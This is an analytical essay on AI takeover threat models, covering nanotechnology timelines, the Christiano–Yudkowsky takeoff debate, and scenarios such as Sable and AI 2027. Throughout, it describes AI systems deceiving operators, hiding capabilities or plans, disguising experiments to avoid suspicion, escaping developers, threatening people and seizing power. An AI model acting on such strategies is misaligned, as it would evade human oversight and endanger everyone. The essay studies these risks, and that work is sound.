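The Human Genome Project is the supplement's main example of people reducing a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. That late acceleration supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but the project still took 13 years, and the improvements had to be developed along the way. The example shows that clever people can speed up experiments, but it gives little reason to expect a hundredfold gain from the start.

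Their other case is Einstein's general theory of relativity. They say astronomers first tested it on new data eight years later, during the solar eclipse of 1919, but the finished theory dates from 1915, so the wait was closer to four years. They argue that the wait delayed nothing important, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's didn't. A faster civilization with satellites could have tested it in less than a day by comparing clocks.

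Einstein got a great deal out of very little data, but the measurements of Mercury already existed, and his theory had to explain only a few clean regularities. A designer of nanomachines needs to know how thousands of particular parts behave when they touch, and most of those parts have never existed. The satellite test is quick only for a civilization that already has satellites. Similarly, a superintelligence might need only a few days of experiments on nanomachines, but it would first need the equipment to run them.

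### What AI has sped up so far

Nobody has a good estimate of how long this would take. The research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), observed that people have thought hard about how capable AI may become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop something like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI wants someone to define the technology exactly, state how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time.

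It gives only one public example, a study by Damon Binder of solar power in an economy with plenty of robot labor, which found that the system could double in weeks. A similar study of nanotechnology could be useful even though nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a replicator within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, a superintelligence still might, but the disagreement would be narrower.

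The evidence about AI's reasoning is much better. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) and Aaronson's other posts that fall describe AI solving one famous problem after another in theoretical computer science. OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how slow certain searches must be. A startup using an internal Claude model proved a conjecture on the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson helped pose in 2009. These results make it hard to argue that AI couldn't do the thinking part of nanotechnology. They provide little evidence about the experiments, because a computer can check a proof without any laboratory work.

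OpenAI drew the same contrast between mathematics and biology in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The company connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks to improve a method for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% lower cost per gram of protein and a 27% higher yield than the best earlier results.

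R&D World reported a total of 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, with little human involvement. Any human team would struggle to work at that pace. Still, those six months improved one known recipe, with results that standard instruments could measure. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which might need fewer experiments, but each chemical reaction would still take just as long.

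The A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and bake powders to make new materials, gives an idea of how much robots could speed up experiments. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the lab gets through rounds of experiments about 100 times faster than a human researcher. But when a rack jams or a sample spills, the system alerts a graduate student, who often has to fix the problem. The lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* also needed a correction after other researchers questioned whether its materials were new. And baking powders is much easier to automate than placing atoms in a vacuum near absolute zero.

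Much faster experiments are realistic where people have already built the right machines. Nobody has built them for diamondoid replicators, so an AI would have to get that equipment built before it could speed up the experiments.

A remote-controlled laboratory reduces the number of people an AI has to fool, but each round of experiments also gives somebody another chance to become suspicious. If the chance of suspicion were 1% per round, and the rounds were independent, an AI would get through 100 rounds unnoticed about 37% of the time and 500 rounds less than 1% of the time. It could improve its odds by hiding the experiments in ordinary research or by learning more from each test. In the extreme case, Yudkowsky's single email, there would be almost nothing for anyone to notice, but the AI would have to get the most right without checking.

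### Who would keep the AI running?

AI Impacts, a research group, replied to Yudkowsky that an AI that killed everyone today would not survive, because it still depends on human industry. AI runs on specialized chips that last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary skill isn't written down, because engineers learn it from each other on the job.

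A superintelligence might be able to learn all of this. But AI Impacts thinks it would have to practice before it could be sure, and people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could try to persuade or force the skilled workers to cooperate, but there are a great many of them, spread around the world. An AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but it would also have less reason to seize power and kill people.

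A reader complained that the post never seriously considers how an AI would try to solve these problems. Partial solutions do seem to exist. For instance, an AI that needed only a few computers could run on existing chips for years if it had reliable power. That would give it time to build its own industry, but it would still need robots or some other way to do physical work.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that replicators of the kind Drexler described could join together to build larger things, including power plants, so the AI would no longer need people. The same invention would therefore serve as a weapon and replace human industry. dankrad agrees that this is why nanobots are important. There are easier ways to kill nearly everyone, but most of them would leave the AI unable to keep running or expand. Until it can replace human industry, the AI has a reason to cooperate, and people have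 time to study and correct it.

But an AI couldn't strike safely with replicators that can only copy themselves. Freitas pointed out that replicators can be designed to do nothing else. Machines like that could cover the Earth and still be unable to produce a computer chip. The AI would need replicators that could make other things too, and it would have good reason to test that they could build and power its computers before it killed the people who do so now. Those tests would add to the time it had to stay hidden and would be harder to hide than a vial of molecules.

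## Would the world see it coming?

Even if an AI hid its replicator project, weaker AIs might already have put people on guard. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, raised this objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), published within weeks of Yudkowsky's list. He accepts that people would quickly be doomed if someone "magically" handed them an extraordinarily powerful AI and they failed to align it. But he thinks anyone is very unlikely to get such an AI so suddenly. He expects developers to build slightly weaker AIs first, which will either kill people in "more boring ways" or greatly speed up human research. Either way, the AI that could win with nanotechnology would arrive in a world very different from the one in Yudkowsky's example.

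Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that conceals how capable it is until it can strike. Christiano replies that training works against this. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it toward whatever scores better, and they give impressive work high scores. A model that held back would score worse, so training would tend to make it stop holding back. He concludes that people would see an AI do something only slightly less impressive before any AI could develop molecular nanotechnology.

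This is a good reason to expect people to know roughly how capable AIs are, but it doesn't mean they would know what the AIs want. Christiano grants that, above some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because a high score preserves their influence. An AI could do its best on every research problem and hide only its plans. Training also rewards only the abilities that developers ask for, and few would ask a model to show how well it could build a secret weapon.

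Christiano also agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that people can't learn from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejects that second claim because people can already study small models of the ways alignment goes wrong. In his view, the danger is that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

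Even so, Christiano writes that there is "a good chance" of an abrupt "coup" in which AIs permanently take power and people have little opportunity to resist. He complains that people tend to replace this risk with duller stories. He thinks it would take less than a year to go from AIs that only do research to AIs that control robots everywhere. He and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about what would happen before the coup.

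### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the two men's debate in late 2021, notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is growth of nearly 3% a year, while doubling in four years takes about 19%. People could therefore hardly miss a slow takeoff in this sense, but they might have only a few years to respond. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

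Yudkowsky told Christiano he mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 ...". He thinks regulation would keep early AI from changing the economy much. A company might build an excellent self-driving car and then wait years for permission to sell it, but regulation would not delay an AI's attack on humanity. Economic statistics could therefore look ordinary until the attack, even if the technology had improved steadily.

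Yudkowsky also argues that steady improvement can have sudden effects, and his clearest example is a nuclear reactor. Each neutron in a chain reaction releases more neutrons, and the outcome depends on the average number that go on to cause another round. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, an average of 0.999 would leave about 45 after 10,000 rounds, while an average of 1.001 would produce about 22 billion. An engineer who measured only the average would see it rise by 0.2%. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI becomes good enough to improve itself.

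Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. If one system could become overwhelmingly powerful in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month. How much warning this gives depends on the time between the two systems. It could be short, just as a reactor can pass its critical threshold very quickly if someone keeps pulling out the control rods. Christiano expects that time to be years, while Yudkowsky thinks it could be a month or an hour.

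Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what evolution implies for AI. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to spaceships. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in a mind can open up a huge range of abilities at once. Christiano points out that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so it could leave an easy improvement unused for a long time. AI companies want useful machines and would look for such improvements early. Christiano's explanation seems right, but it assumes that companies know where to look. Yudkowsky replies that important inventions often come from a small group working on something slightly different from what everyone else is investing in.

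### Reasons to stay quiet until the end

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that could hide only 95% of a plot from its operators would have good reason not to begin one, because they would probably catch it. An AI that was sure it could hide everything would act. The second AI might be only slightly more capable than the first, yet it would defeat people who had seen nothing from the first. In the debate summary's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best plan is to wait a year.

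Christiano claims that weaker AIs would kill people in more boring ways first. This claim is weakened by the fact that they would do so only if they expected to get away with it or planned badly. Failures by careless AIs still seem likely, since developers run many systems and some will misjudge their chances. But people may not see those failures as a warning about more careful AIs.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both doubt that people would respond well even to a clear warning, and both cite Covid-19. Yudkowsky noted that governments had not built many more vaccine factories in response to a visible, fairly predictable pandemic. Christiano wrote that in 2019 he had thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a challenge of this size, and that the pandemic lowered his confidence.

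Yudkowsky and Christiano did settle one bet. Christiano gave a chance of less than 8% that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded. By the rule he had proposed, anyone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, though he added that neither had thought about the question very carefully.

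AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is weak evidence about takeoff. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had done. The gold also followed visible progress, since Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier. Christiano's forecast about investment has held up better. He expected spending on AI to climb steeply well before any catastrophe, and technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

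### Would defenses spread along with the technology?

In a 2024 forum discussion, one commenter extended the gradual view to nanotechnology itself. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky mistakenly puts a future weapon into a world with today's defenses. The commenter expected nanotechnology to develop in predictable steps and to be held by many companies and governments, rather than by one small laboratory run by an AI. People would foresee the possible attacks and prepare for them. By then, the commenter thought, it might even be possible to copy human minds into computers, where biological viruses couldn't infect them.

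The general point is stronger than the example of uploaded minds. Uploading may be at least as hard to achieve as nanomachines. It would protect humanity only if a great many people had already been copied, and an AI might find a computer easier to attack than a body. Simpler defenses such as air monitors would help more if people installed them in time. But defenders have to pay for equipment, get it approved and install it nearly everywhere, while an attacker needs only one gap. Yudkowsky said that scientists can design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time goes to bureaucracy.

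Yudkowsky and Soares also think an attacker might not need to be far ahead. On the nanotechnology page of the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they write that an AI with a lead of "mere months" could plausibly use its replicators to destroy every competitor, human or AI. This is believable at the growth rates they assume, since the whole attack would fit into three months even if the wind had to carry the machines around the world. But this assumes the AI already has working replicators. Rivals who had been following the same research closely might have recognized the danger and begun building defenses before the leader finished.

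The argument from spreading defenses is weaker if the dangerous AI comes as a surprise. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, expects a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain does. He thinks it might need only about one computer chip to match a human mind, and that it could become superintelligent in a world much like today's. In that case, people might have learned little about it from years of experience with current chatbots, and nobody would have built defenses with help from its weaker predecessors.

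Byrnes's account of what happens next doesn't rely on nanotechnology. In a 2025 exchange, he suggested that such an AI could get hold of huge sums of money, break into almost every computer system and run copies of itself around the world within days or weeks. It could then hire, trick or threaten people to get them to prevent any rival AI and start epidemics. His opponent objected that the AI's machines would fail once human industry stopped. Byrnes answered that one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots would be enough to start scavenging for more, and the opponent agreed that an AI off the power grid could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

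Byrnes also cited Stalin as proof that someone with only human abilities can take control of a huge country. His opponent replied that Stalin took years, already held a powerful office and inherited a working state. An AI could plausibly take power in the same way, but the takeover would be gradual, and people could watch it happen even if they misunderstood it.

### Four ways to lose

In Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer and quietly collects money, computers and human helpers. Sable has a large lead over other AIs but no general-purpose nanotechnology. It strengthens its position with an engineered epidemic, which leaves the survivors more dependent on machines. People notice many things going wrong but don't work out the cause in time to act together. Sable becomes vastly more intelligent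 only after humans have lost any real control.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, starts with a much more public build-up. (Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky's reasoning as kokotajlod in the comments on titotal's post.) In its "race" ending, an American company finds evidence that its best AI is misaligned. The news leaks and alarms the public, but the company and the government carry on because China is close behind. The AIs come to run much of the economy, including new factories full of robots. The leading American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, make a deal with each other. In 2030, once they no longer need people, they use hidden biological weapons that kill almost everyone within hours.

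*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a scenario with no attack. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want, and people have less power to insist. Each step might look sensible to whoever takes it. Humanity could permanently lose control, and perhaps eventually die out, without any AI planning it.

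| Scenario | Warning signs | Open conflict | Rival AIs | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2022 example | None that people notice | None | None able to stop it | Everyone dies within about a second |
| Part II of the 2025 book | Many, but people don't identify the cause | No recognized war with the AI | Weaker ones | A fast transformation after humans have lost control |
| "Race" ending of *AI 2027* | Leaked evidence and years of visible change | An arms race between countries, but no war with the AIs | A strong Chinese one, which cooperates | Most people die within hours |
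| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Visible throughout | None needed | Many, competing with each other | No single moment |

The ending of *AI 2027* shows that a sudden defeat can follow a slow build-up. Christiano defines a slow takeoff by how fast the economy grows before AI becomes overwhelming, while Yudkowsky's one second is how long the killing takes. A long build-up might make the defeat quicker, because an AI that people had trusted with factories, laboratories and weapons would have less left to seize. Christiano similarly says that handing AIs control of killer robots could speed up a coup.

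The build-up would still matter a great deal because it would give people years to study the AIs, refuse to hand over more control or stop development. People have that opportunity in *AI 2027* but don't take it, while in Yudkowsky's example they never get it. The first story should be much less frightening than the second to someone who thinks governments would act on a clear warning, but not to someone who expects them to ignore it.

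### How long is the lead in 2026?

The best public evidence on lead time comes from comparing closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

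Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found an average gap of four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would handle new problems.

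A gap of three to ten months supports the commenter's expectation that the technology will spread. If the gap persists, any ability that appears in a public model will soon be available to thousands of companies, universities and governments, including people working on defense. People who wanted to cause harm could download the same models. The gap is also consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which doesn't require a lead of years.

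The gap in days is also a poor guide to the gap in power, which depends on how fast AI is improving. If some measure of the leader's ability doubled every year, a rival three months behind would be at 84% of the leader's level. If AI research sped up until the same measure doubled every week, a rival three months behind would be at about 1/8,000 of the leader's level. The numbers are invented, but they show how a lead that seems harmless today could become decisive even if it stayed the same number of days.

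These comparisons also leave out models that companies keep internal, such as the Claude model that proved Aaronson's quantum-computing conjecture. That proof supports Christiano's expectation that people will see AI do impressive research before it can build nanomachines, but the public learned of it only because the people involved announced it. A company could also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and a comparison of public scores would miss this. If a takeoff began that way, the company's staff would see any warning signs first, and everyone else would depend on what the staff chose, or were allowed, to report.
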